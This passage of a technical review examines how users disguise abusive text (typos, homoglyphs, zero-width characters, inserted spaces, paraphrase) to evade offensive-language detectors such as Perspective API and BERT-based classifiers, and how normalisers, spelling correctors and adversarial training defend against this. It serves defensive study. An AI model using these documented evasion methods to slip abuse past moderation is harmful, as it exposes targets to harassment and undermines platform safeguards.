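# Adversarial training and input normalisation as defences for offensive-language detectors, and where they fail

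## What do offensive-language detectors do, and how is text disguised to get past them?

An offensive-language detector is a classifier that labels text as abusive, hateful or toxic, or scores how likely it is to be so. Publishers and social media platforms use detectors because users post far more comments than human moderators can read. Researchers use them to measure abuse in online discussions or to filter training text for language models. Some users try to evade detectors by changing how they write offensive words. Such a change, called a perturbation, leaves the text readable to people but may change the detector's output. Unperturbed text is called clean text.

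Most defences are forms of input normalisation or adversarial training. Input normalisation rewrites text towards a standard form before the detector reads it, so that "idiiot" becomes "idiot". Adversarial training trains the detector on perturbed examples that keep their original labels, so that it learns to flag "idiiot" as written.

### From text to score to decision

Formally, a detector is a function. The one in *HABERTOR* (2020) takes a sequence of words s = [w₁, w₂, …, wₙ] and outputs P(y = 1 | s), an estimate of the probability that s is hate speech. Developers train the function on comments that human annotators have labelled, adjusting it so that its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible.

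The best-known detector is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered free since 2017. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), it takes a sentence or short text, without any information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what, and returns scores for six attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat. It is safer to treat a score as a measure of the model's confidence than as the share of readers who would agree, although users often do the latter. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes a toxicity score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real forum resembles, and the scores do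 not correspond to severity or to agreement among annotators.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold. Suppose a forum flags everything that scores 0.7 or more, and "You are an idiot" scores 0.9. An attacker only has to lower that score to 0.69. The forum could lower its threshold to 0.4 to catch more disguised insults, but it would also flag more harmless comments. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often set thresholds separately for each study and didn't report them, so the same perturbation can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

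### How a detector reads a word

Detectors split text into different units, and much of their weakness to misspelling comes from this step. A word-based model has a fixed list of words, its vocabulary, and a separate vector (a row of numbers) for each. Nothing links "idiot" to "idiiot", and *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (Bodapati, Gella and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that such models can treat two spellings of a word as two different words. A word outside the vocabulary usually receives a marker shared by all unknown words. One detector examined in *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) had come to associate this marker with harmless text, so a misspelt insult would have counted as evidence that the text was harmless.

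Character-based models often use n-grams, overlapping runs of n characters. Split into pairs, "idiot" gives id, di, io and ot. The misspelling "idiiot" keeps all four and adds ii. Split into runs of three, "idiot" gives idi, dio and iot, and the misspelling keeps only idi and iot. A single typo therefore leaves most of the features that such a detector uses intact.

Most current language models use a subword tokeniser, which cuts text into the word fragments the model reads. One common kind, byte-pair encoding, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). Frequent words end up as one piece and rarer words as several. Each piece has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector.

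Adding one letter to a word can change a detector's input as much as replacing the word would. Suppose a vocabulary contains "idiot" as a whole word and the fragments "id", "ii" and "ot". (This vocabulary is invented; real ones differ, and so do the splits they produce.) "Idiot" matches an entry exactly, so it becomes one piece with one vector, which training on abusive comments has tied closely to abuse. "Idiiot" has no entry. A tokeniser like that of BERT, a language model on which many detectors build, looks for the longest entry that matches the start of the word and finds "id". It repeats this on the remainder and finds "ii", then "ot". The model therefore receives three vectors, none of which is the vector for "idiot".

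The same thing happens with real tokenisers. BERT's tokeniser splits the misspelling "natuee" into "nat", "ue" and "e", according to *Noisy Text Data* (2020), and "nat" has a meaning unrelated to nature. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a single typo split one-piece words into two to five pieces.

However, splitting a word into pieces does not by itself prevent detection. The BERT-based detector in *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) split the correctly spelt insult "moron" into "mo" and "ron", and a detector can learn from labelled examples that this pair is abusive. Detection becomes harder when the model has rarely or never seen a sequence of pieces used with that meaning. Even then, some of the meaning may survive. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models have internal mechanisms for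 recovering the original word from a different set of pieces.

To test how much the tokeniser matters, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models with the same architecture, training data sources and starting values but different tokenisers. They then asked the models easy general-knowledge questions, first in clean text and then with perturbations. English noise such as typos, homoglyphs and spacing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 15% relative to the clean questions, ranging from 10% to 19% across tokenisers. Model size made little difference, as models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and the same tokeniser had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22% over all perturbations. These models were not offensive-language detectors, so the percentages do not apply directly to detectors, but detectors built on such models use the same tokenisers.

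A detector can avoid broken words by dropping the vocabulary and reading the bytes in which a computer stores the text. Jigsaw did this when it added ten languages to Perspective in December 2021. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) argued that rigid vocabularies are vulnerable to misspellings and obfuscation. They tested their byte-level model on English comments with up to half of the letters replaced by readable substitutes. It did better than the subword models at every level of obfuscation above zero, but all the models lost accuracy as the level rose.

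### Four kinds of disguise

The attacker must get the message past the detector while keeping it readable as abuse. These aims conflict, because a message scrambled beyond recognition will evade the detector but won't insult anyone. Attackers can disguise text and still be understood because people are very tolerant readers. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, review psychological research in which readers coped well with words whose inner letters were out of order. They add that similar-looking characters can replace one another without much effect on comprehension.

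A perturbation type is a set of changes made in the same way, such as swapping letters or inserting spaces. The types fall into four groups, and a defence against one group may do nothing against another.

The most familiar kind of disguise changes a word's characters, as in "idiiot". These changes include typos, digits in place of letters, homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different computer codes) and zero-width characters (which are stored in the text but not shown on the screen). A word altered with homoglyphs or zero-width characters can look exactly like the original to a person.

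Changing word boundaries means adding or removing spaces without changing the letters, as in "you are an id iot". This split turns one known word into two unknown ones for a word-based detector, but preserves most of the n-grams that a character-based detector uses.

A writer can disguise abuse by adding harmless text, called a distractor, and leaving the insult unchanged. In "You are an idiot. I hope the garden is doing well", the second sentence is a distractor and may lower the score a detector gives the message. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that a message containing abuse is abusive even if the rest of it is friendly. A classifier that adds up the evidence for each side has no such rule built in, so friendly words can offset the abuse.

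People can disguise an insult by replacing it with a synonym or a paraphrase, such as "You are not the brightest bulb in the box". A spelling corrector would not change this sentence because every word in it is spelt correctly.

Gröndahl and colleagues distinguished the first three groups. The fourth corresponds to replacing words with equivalents and paraphrasing sentences in the survey by Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*. They also describe attacks that combine several levels of change. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) lists misspelling, inserted punctuation and coded terms among the tactics of real users.

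### What the attacker knows

Alsmadi and colleagues distinguish white-box from black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, so they can calculate which part of a message contributes most to its score and change that part first. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, but can still submit a message, check the score, alter the message and try again, or use rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere.

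An experiment in *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives an idea of how much access to a model helps an attacker. BERT classified clean sentences by sentiment with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy to 86.1%, and one typo in the word with the largest gradient, the word to which the model's output was most sensitive, lowered it to 69.0%. A typo in the least sensitive word lowered it by little more than one percentage point. Calculating gradients requires access to the model. Such access may well help less in abuse detection, because anyone can guess that "idiot" is the word that counts in "You are an idiot".

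Between these extremes are attackers who know only some things about the detector, such as what data it was trained on. Attackers also differ in whether they know the defence. An adaptive attacker knows it and changes tactics in response. For example, if a platform starts correcting misspellings, its abusive users may turn to paraphrase. A test on a fixed set of perturbed messages cannot capture this change in tactics.

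### The 2017 test of Perspective

Research on disguised text and offensive-language detectors began to grow rapidly in February 2017, shortly after Google and Jigsaw had launched Perspective with a public demonstration page. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) entered altered versions of nine of the page's example sentences and recorded their toxicity scores, without access to the model or its training data. One sentence about climate change, which ended in "you're an idiot", scored 84%, but changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered the score to 20%. Adding dots inside words, putting spaces between letters and swapping letters had similar effects. The nine original sentences scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered versions scored between 2% and 20%.

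Hosseini and colleagues demonstrated the attack on only nine sentences, too few to measure a failure rate. The attacker they described keeps trying changes until one works, and they noted that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words. They also found false positives, such as the climate sentence, which still scored 73% when it ended in "you're not an idiot".

Hosseini and colleagues had already proposed both kinds of defence. They thought a spell checker in front of the detector would catch many of the perturbations but might raise more false alarms. Adversarial training might make the detector more robust, but they doubted that anyone could train it on every variant of every word. They also proposed temporarily blocking users after repeated failed attempts, which acts on the account rather than the text.

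The examples soon went out of date. When Gröndahl and colleagues submitted the same altered sentences in 2018, the scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.94, and the "idiiot" sentence scored 0.94 against 0.95 for its clean version. They concluded that Perspective had been updated. A different disguise still brought all nine sentences below 0.40. Jigsaw kept retraining the model without version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer prompts from a standard set as toxic than an earlier version had. Any published attack on Perspective therefore describes only the version that was running when the test was done.

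Perspective is still running as of October 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active until 31 December 2026, Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026, and it will not help customers move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. These scores record how Perspective rated that material, but nobody will be able to test it on newly perturbed sentences after the shutdown.

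### Measuring an attack

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are abusive. Its detector flags 90 messages: 80 of the abusive ones and 10 harmless ones. Recall is the share of abusive messages that the detector flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are abusive, 80/90 = 0.89. F1 combines them in a single figure that is high only when both are high:

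F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84.

Now the abusive users perturb their messages, and 60 of the 80 that the detector had caught get through. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly flagged messages that the attack gets past the detector, is 60/80 = 75%. If the 20 messages that the detector had missed still get through, and its results on the harmless messages stay the same, the figures change as follows.

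| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Abusive messages missed | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| F1, abusive class | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| F1, weighted by class size | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The last row shows how an average can hide missed abuse. Some papers, including that of Bodapati and colleagues, calculate F1 separately for abusive and harmless messages, then average the two scores, weighted by the number of messages of each kind. Because harmless messages are far more common, the average falls by only 0.08 even though the detector now misses three quarters of the abuse it used to catch.

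Attack success rate leaves out the abuse that a detector misses without any attack. A detector with a recall of 0.30 on clean text and an attack success rate of 10% catches 27 of 100 abusive messages under attack, while one with a recall of 0.90 and an attack success rate of 50% catches 45. Neither recall nor attack success rate accounts for false alarms. A detector that flagged all 1,000 messages would have perfect recall and an attack success rate of zero, but a precision of 0.10.

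## How does rule-based normalisation work, and what does it miss?

A rule-based normaliser is a fixed series of text replacements that runs before the tokeniser. It has no trained parameters, so a developer can read every rule and predict its output. But it can undo only the changes that someone has written a rule for. A typical series has five steps: Unicode normalisation, removal of zero-width characters, homoglyph mapping, removal of inserted punctuation and spaces, and pattern matching for partly censored words.

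### The five steps

Computers store characters as numbers assigned by the Unicode standard, which has several characters for what readers would call the same letter. For example, besides the ordinary "i", it has a full-width i, a superscript i and versions in various mathematical fonts. People read all of them as "i", but a tokeniser may treat them as unrelated symbols.

Unicode normalisation merges many of these variants. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four versions, of which NFKC is the most useful against disguise. NFKC breaks each character into its simplest parts, puts any accents in a fixed order, and then rejoins letters and accents. This turns full-width and superscript letters into plain ones. Accented letters keep their accents, so "ïdiot" stays "ïdiot" unless the normaliser also deletes accents. NFKC doesn't change text that contains only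 ASCII characters (the unaccented letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard). The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it erases distinctions that sometimes matter, such as the one between i⁹ and i9.

NFKC leaves the common zero-width characters in place, so the normaliser has to delete them separately. This does little harm in English, but other languages need some of these characters. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the Unicode Consortium's standard for checking usernames and similar identifiers, gives a Persian example in which the same letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width character and "names" without it. The standard suggests allowing such characters only where the script needs them. A normaliser could similarly delete them only between Latin letters.

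Homoglyph mapping deals with characters that look alike but belong to different alphabets. NFKC keeps the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" apart because they are different letters, so the normaliser needs a table that lists each look-alike with its replacement. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, confusables.txt, which covers about 6,565 characters according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo. The file is meant for detecting look-alike names, not for normalising text. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, also by paultendo, explains that a program converts two usernames to a common form and checks whether the results match. That form doesn't have to be readable, whereas a normaliser must produce a word the detector can recognise. The file and NFKC also give different replacements for 31 characters, so the result for those can depend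 on which step runs first.

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a counting rule for inserted punctuation. The normaliser splits the message at its spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If the count is below a threshold, or the word resembles a web address, the normaliser leaves the word unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the extra marks with spaces and joins any run of single characters. "I.d.i.o.t" first becomes "I d i o t" and then "Idiot". The threshold keeps the normaliser from changing ordinary words such as "don't" and "well-known".

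Pattern matching restores partly censored words. Bitton and colleagues started from a list of toxic terms that users often censor and wrote a pattern for each. The first and last letters must be intact, punctuation marks may replace any letters between them, and the length must match the original word. The pattern for "idiot" therefore matches "id**t" and "i***t", but not "idio*". Their examples of censorship include words with a hidden last letter, which the patterns, as described, would miss.

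### Two sentences, one corrected and one not

Suppose a user posts "You idiot, only an idiot would trust that idiot" and disguises each "idiot" differently. The first has a full-width i, a zero-width character (shown here as ▯) and a Cyrillic о. The second has dots between its letters, and the third has two asterisks. The normaliser's punctuation threshold is three marks.

| Step | Text after the step |
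|---|---|
| As posted | You ｉd▯iоt, only an i.d.i.o.t would trust that id**t |
| Unicode normalisation | You id▯iоt, only an i.d.i.o.t would trust that id**t |
| Removal of zero-width characters | You idiоt, only an i.d.i.o.t would trust that id**t |
| Homoglyph mapping | You idiot, only an i.d.i.o.t would trust that id**t |
| Removal of inserted punctuation and spaces | You idiot, only an idiot would trust that id**t |
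| Pattern matching | You idiot, only an idiot would trust that idiot |

The third "idiot" shows how the rules can interfere. With a threshold of two, the punctuation rule would have turned "id**t" into "id t", and the pattern for "idiot" would not have matched. A lower threshold catches more inserted punctuation but also splits more censored words before the last step can restore them.

The sentence "You are an idoit, a real id iot" reaches the detector unchanged. Every character is plain ASCII, so the first three steps do nothing. The only punctuation mark is at the end of a word and doesn't replace a letter. The pieces "id" and "iot" are longer than one character, so the joining rule doesn't apply.

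Rules for misspellings such as swapped letters are hard to write because they require knowledge of words. Swapping neighbouring letters back requires recognising "idoit" as a misspelling of "idiot", which is a task for a spelling corrector or a trained model. Digits are also ambiguous. The "1" in "id1ot" stands for i, but elsewhere it may stand for l, and in "10 people" it is part of a number.

These gaps matter because detectors miss such spellings. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested the then-current version of Perspective on short hateful sentences. Perspective flagged 98.6% of those that openly expressed strong hatred, but 88.7% of those with swapped letters, 74.3% of those with missing letters and 68.2% of those with digits or symbols in place of letters.

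### Matching disguised words to a list

A filter can handle ambiguous characters by searching for words chosen in advance. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, put such a filter in front of Perspective. It searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms in plain English, allowing for look-alike characters, inserted punctuation or spaces, and repeated letters. It then replaces each match with the plain term and passes the corrected comment to Perspective. Because "idiots" is on the list, the filter can convert "!d10ts" to "idiots" without a general rule about what "1" and "0" mean.

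They took 24 comments that Perspective's website rated above 60% for toxicity and generated 1,000 disguised versions of each at a moderate level of corruption and another 1,000 at a severe level, which changed nearly every character of the toxic terms. Without the filter, the average score fell below about 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the moderate level and for 22 at the severe level. With the filter, most averages came within 0.03 of the original comment's score. The largest remaining drops were 0.15 at the moderate level and 0.26 at the severe level. Processing time roughly doubled, but this included network delays from calls to two separate web services.

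The test favoured the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built its list by running every word of the 24 comments through Perspective and keeping those that scored above 50%, so the disguised comments contained the same toxic terms as the list. They also disguised those terms with the kinds of change that the filter could reverse. The results therefore show that the matching works, but not how much abuse the filter would catch on a forum where people use other insults.

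A second experiment in the same paper suggests what happens when a word is missing from the list. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano tried to reduce false alarms on negated insults by deleting phrases such as "not idiots". This brought most scores below 0.5, but some comments still scored high because they contained words such as "dishonest" and "short-sighted", which Perspective had begun to treat as toxic after the list was compiled. The list was out of date within months, and users' vocabulary changes as well. Even for listed words, the paper leaves swapped letters and groups of characters that together resemble one letter to future work.

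### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

The Adversarial Text Normalizer, built by Bitton and colleagues at Meta, depends less on a word list, using one only in its rule for censored words. Its other rules handle inserted and replaced characters in any word, harmless or not. For replacements, it uses its own tables, which link unusual Unicode characters to keyboard characters.

The normaliser took about 13 milliseconds per example (77 examples a second) on a server with a 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon. In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured a hate-speech detector based on RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, at about 151 milliseconds per example (6.61 a second) without a graphics card. The machines may have differed, but on these figures the normaliser would add less than a tenth to the processing time. The share would be larger with a faster detector. Bitton and colleagues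 kept to simple text operations because they thought that anything requiring an understanding of words would take too much computing power.

They tested the normaliser on five RoBERTa detectors from *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), a project in which people wrote messages to fool a detector and the researchers then retrained it on those messages. They used the project's own test set of 4,120 hateful and harmless messages, and 2,563 cases from HateCheck. They perturbed both sets in nine ways with a software library, at a randomly chosen strength for each message. They included some types of perturbation that the normaliser had no rule for, to check that it would not make them worse.

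### What the percentages measure

Bitton and colleagues describe their results as accuracy, but the numbers in their appendix cannot all be accuracies. One detector scored 32.41% on the smallest test, which had 98 messages. As an accuracy, that would mean 31.8 correct messages, and the count has to be a whole number.

The scores do fit an average of two F1 values, one for hateful messages and one for harmless messages, with equal weight. Vidgen and colleagues report this average, known as macro F1, for the same detectors, and the evaluation platform that Bitton and colleagues used also measures performance by F1. On a test set with no harmless messages the average behaves oddly. Every flag is correct, so precision is 1, and with a recall of r the two values are:

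F1 (hateful) = 2r / (1 + r)

F1 (harmless) = 0

Their average is r / (1 + r), where r is the share of hateful messages the detector flags. This is at most 50%, when the detector flags every message. If it flags 47 of 98 hateful messages, it scores 47 / (98 + 47) = 32.41%, which matches the published figure. The other nine scores from that test also correspond to whole numbers of flagged messages.

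HateCheck has the same problem. Röttger and colleagues labelled 2,563 of its 3,728 cases as hateful, and Bitton and colleagues used the same number. One detector's seemingly poor score of 47.78% on the unperturbed cases corresponds to a recall of about 91%, which matches the 91% that Vidgen and colleagues reported for what appears to be the same detector. For any such score s, recall is s / (1 − s).

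This changes how to read the two largest gains, both of which came from removing zero-width characters. On the *Learning from the Worst* test set, which contains both hateful and non-hateful messages, the best result raised macro F1 from 48.96 to 81.14, a gain of 32.18 points. On HateCheck, the best result raised it from 0.58 to 49.47, a gain of 48.89 points. The share of hateful messages that the HateCheck detector caught rose from 0.6% to 98%, so the published gain is only about half the gain in recall.

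### Results by perturbation type

The next table averages the results over the five detectors. The HateCheck columns give recall, recalculated from the published scores.

| Perturbation | *Learning from the Worst*, macro F1 without normaliser | With normaliser | HateCheck, recall without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 | 88% | 88% |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 | 16% | 88% |
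| Unusual fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 | 34% | 87% |
| Unicode homoglyphs | 55.5 | 73.5 | 61% | 88% |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 | 36% | 65% |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 | 22% | 52% |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as 1 for i | 53.9 | 54.2 | 83% | 83% |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 | 75% | 74% |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 | 79% | 78% |
| Merged words | 71.7 | 71.7 | 88% | 88% |

The normaliser almost completely reverses changes that involve unusual characters, because the original letter is either still present or has a known replacement. Inserted punctuation and spaces are harder because both also occur in ordinary text, and the rules recover only part of the loss. With inserted spaces, one detector scored 1.27 points lower on the *Learning from the Worst* set after normalisation. Typos, keyboard look-alikes, split words and merged words pass through almost unchanged. Bitton and colleagues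 list keyboard look-alikes among the replacements their design covers, but their own example shows them uncorrected, which is consistent with the scores.

Bitton and colleagues report that zero-width characters cut the accuracy of a detector retrained on adversarial data to less than 15%. That figure comes from an average of 12.1 over five detectors, which equals a recall of about 16%. Individual detectors ranged from 0% to 44%. The one that fell to zero seems to be the first in the series, which Vidgen and colleagues trained only on existing datasets. But the detector that Bitton and colleagues label as trained on all the rounds caught only 0.6%, so retraining on messages that people had written to fool a detector gave no reliable protection against these characters.

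Some language models don't have this weakness. Bitton and colleagues repeated the experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement supports or contradicts another. The largest gain in their appendix was 30.9 points, again from removing zero-width characters. But a model based on BERT scored 53.8% on one test set both with and without zero-width characters, probably because BERT's standard text preparation already discards them. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, lost less than one point to unusual fonts. Part of the normaliser's success on hate speech may therefore come from basic cleaning that the RoBERTa detectors lacked.

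The HateCheck results don't measure false alarms, because all the messages were hateful. This may explain why keyboard look-alikes seem nearly harmless there, with recall at 83%, but lower performance by 20 points on the mixed test set. A detector that flags garbled text regardless of its meaning would produce this pattern. HateCheck's sentences are also short and explicit, which could make them easier to recognise when misspelt. Even before perturbation, 760 of the 2,563 cases contained swapped letters, added spaces or similar changes.

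On the unperturbed messages, normalisation changed each hate-speech score by at most 0.25 points. This is good evidence that the rules do little damage to short English messages, but it doesn't cover ordinary text that mixes alphabets.

### The red-team test

The automatic tests used perturbations that the developers had chosen. Bitton and colleagues also asked members of a cybersecurity red team, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to produce 98 disguised hateful messages. They drew on disguises they had seen online for the first half of the session, then tried to evade the normaliser with access to its code.

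Here the average score rose only from 39.52% to 41.32%, which corresponds to an increase in recall from 66% to 71%. On average, the detectors caught 65 of the 98 messages without the normaliser and 69 with it, leaving 29 undetected. Individual detectors caught between two and eight more messages with the normaliser.

Bitton and colleagues attribute the small gain to the choice of disguises. Many messages contained typos or keyboard look-alikes, which the normaliser didn't correct. The specialists also repeated letters and replaced words with emojis. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano's filter would have collapsed repeated letters in a listed word, but Meta's normaliser had no such rule. The detectors also had less room to improve than in the zero-width test, since they already caught two thirds of the messages. Even so, the normaliser helped them catch only about one in seven of the messages they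 had missed.

Bitton and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the normaliser gives "sufficient robustness gains" against adaptive attackers. They don't define "sufficient", and their test supports the claim only weakly because it was small and pooled messages from both halves of the session. The attackers knew the rules only in the second half, and the result for the second-half messages alone could be better or worse than the average.

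The automatic tests suggest how an adaptive attacker would respond. Without the normaliser, zero-width characters do the most damage on the *Learning from the Worst* set, reducing macro F1 to 46.5. The normaliser stops them from working, but an attacker who switches to inserted spaces can still reduce macro F1 to 51.7. Against an attacker who always picks the most damaging option left, the normaliser therefore raises macro F1 by about 5 points, not 32. The same comparison on HateCheck shows a larger gain, with the lowest recall rising from 16% to 52%. Normalisation removes some of the easiest and least visible disguises, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to try another.

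### Combining rules with retraining

Bitton and colleagues recommend normalisation for changes to characters and retraining for changes to meaning. Their practical argument is strong, because an engineer can handle a new character trick by writing and testing one function, whereas retraining means collecting examples, training the model again and redeploying it. The same function can also run in front of any detector. Retraining, however, does not slow down classification.

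The results support using both normalisation and retraining, at least for these detectors. Normalisation restored performance on text with zero-width characters, which later rounds of retraining had not done. Retraining seems to have helped with typos, for which the normaliser had no rule. The first detector in the series caught 48% of HateCheck sentences with typos, and the fourth caught 87%. Much of that difference reflects the fourth detector's better performance on hateful messages in general, since it caught 97% of the unperturbed cases and the first caught 57%.

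The proposed division of labour remains largely untested, however. All nine automatic perturbations changed characters or spaces, so the experiment did not measure how well retraining handles paraphrase. Bitton and colleagues also did not retrain a detector on text with zero-width characters or unusual fonts. Such retraining might have closed much of the same gap without a normaliser.

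## Can spelling correctors and denoising models recover a disguised word?

Unlike a rule-based normaliser, a spelling corrector uses a dictionary to find the word behind a misspelling such as "idoit". A denoising model is a neural network that learns from many examples to reconstruct clean text from perturbed text, and it predicts which word a misspelling probably stands for. Both methods can fix typos that no rule covers, but they can also pick the wrong word, and the detector then receives a word the user didn't mean.

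Sperduti and Moreo note that spelling correction mainly targets unintentional typos. Someone hiding an insult misspells it deliberately and can choose a misspelling that a corrector handles badly.

### From the nearest word to the likeliest word

The simplest correctors compare spellings. The edit distance between two words is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Idiiot" is at distance 1 from "idiot", because deleting one letter is enough. "Idoit" is at distance 2, because two letters must change, although many correctors count a swap of neighbouring letters as a single edit. The corrector leaves words in its dictionary unchanged and replaces any other word with the nearest entry, usually choosing the more common word when two entries are equally near.

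This procedure fails when the disguise is itself a dictionary word. "You are an idiom" contains no misspelling, so the corrector leaves it unchanged. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, give the example of "duck", which can stand in for a similarly spelt swear word. A corrector can't replace every "duck", because "the duck is swimming" is harmless, and only the surrounding words show which meaning the writer intended.

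A context-aware corrector takes those words into account. For a written word x, it gives each candidate w a score:

score(w) = P(w | context) × P(x | w)

The first factor is the probability that w would appear there, and the second is the probability that someone who meant w would write x. Suppose that after "You are an", the word "idiot" has a probability of 0.002 and "idiom" has a probability of 0.000001. Suppose also that people who mean "idiom" spell it correctly 95% of the time, and that people who mean "idiot" write "idiom" once in 1,000 times. "Idiot" then scores 0.000002 and "idiom" scores 0.00000095, so the corrector changes "idiom" to "idiot". In a sentence about grammar, "idiom" would be far more probable and the corrector would leave it unchanged.

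The result depends heavily on the second factor. If the corrector set the probability of writing "idiom" for "idiot" at only 1 in 10,000, it would keep "idiom" and the insult would remain hidden. A corrector that estimates this probability from accidental typos may well make this mistake, since few people type "idiom" for "idiot" by accident.

### The TextBugger test

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested Microsoft's context-aware spell checker against an automatic attack on toxicity detectors. The attack, also called TextBugger, finds the words that most affect a detector's classification and tries five changes on each: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a character with a look-alike or one from a neighbouring key, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. It keeps the change that changes the score most, and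 continues until the classification flips or the text has drifted too far from its original meaning.

Li and colleagues ran the program on Wikipedia comments against five detectors, using only the scores the detectors returned. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the detector's classification.

| Detector | Attack success rate without spell checker | With spell checker | Relative reduction |
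|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 41% |
| IBM Natural Language Classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% | 76% |
| fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 50% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 51% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 38% |

The checker helped all five detectors, but more than a third of the attacks still worked against three of them. It helped the IBM classifier much more than Perspective, and Li and colleagues did not explain why.

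The checker's success depended on the perturbation type. It corrected fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, such as "silly" for "foolish", which leave no spelling error to find. More surprisingly, it corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in toxic comments, although swaps are among the most common typing errors. Deleted letters were the easiest to correct in toxic comments, and inserted spaces were the easiest in film reviews.

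Li and colleagues thought the word substitutions partly explained why TextBugger still did better than DeepWordBug, an older attack program, after spell checking. The checker reduced DeepWordBug's success rate by a slightly larger proportion than TextBugger's on four of the five detectors. But TextBugger had been more successful on all five before any correction, and this seems to explain most of its lead afterwards.

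The test probably overstates how well spell checking protects against an adaptive attacker, because the program had perturbed the texts to fool an undefended detector. Li and colleagues expected attackers to respond to spell checking with more word substitutions, but they did not test such an attack. They also did not report how many harmless comments the checker altered, so they left unmeasured the false alarms that Hosseini and colleagues had predicted in 2017.

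In the same paper, Li and colleagues ran a small test of adversarial training on three detectors they had trained themselves. They added 2,000 perturbed texts to 20,000 ordinary ones and retrained the detectors. With full access to the original detectors, TextBugger had succeeded in 82.5% to 94.8% of cases. The retrained detectors misclassified between 11.0% and 27.6% of the perturbed texts. Accuracy on clean text fell by about two points for two detectors and rose by 1.6 points for the third. These figures look better than those for spell checking, but the two tests used different detectors and levels of access. The perturbed texts also seem to have come from attacks on the original detectors, and a new attack on the retrained ones might have exposed new weaknesses.

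### A recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, replaced the ordinary spell checker with a neural network designed for misspelt text. It builds on psychological research into how people read words with jumbled letters. The network's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. "Idiot" becomes i, t and {d, i, o}. "Idoit" has the same representation, so the network receives the same input for both spellings. "Idiiot" differs only in having a second i among its inner letters.

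The network then reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the intended word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews in which they had swapped, dropped, added or replaced letters, with the original reviews as the correct answers. Training needs no sentiment or abuse labels, so it can use any collection of clean text, and one recogniser can serve several classifiers.

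The recogniser has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words and marks any other word as unknown. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with an unknown word: leaving it as written, replacing it with a neutral word such as "a", and passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

They tested these options with BERT as a sentiment classifier. Their attack tried every permitted one-letter change in a review until the classifier made a mistake. For two-letter attacks, it kept the most damaging first change and then tried every option for the second. The next table also includes After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker that uses context. Sensitivity is the number of different outputs a recogniser produces from a set of misspellings, as a percentage of the size of that set.

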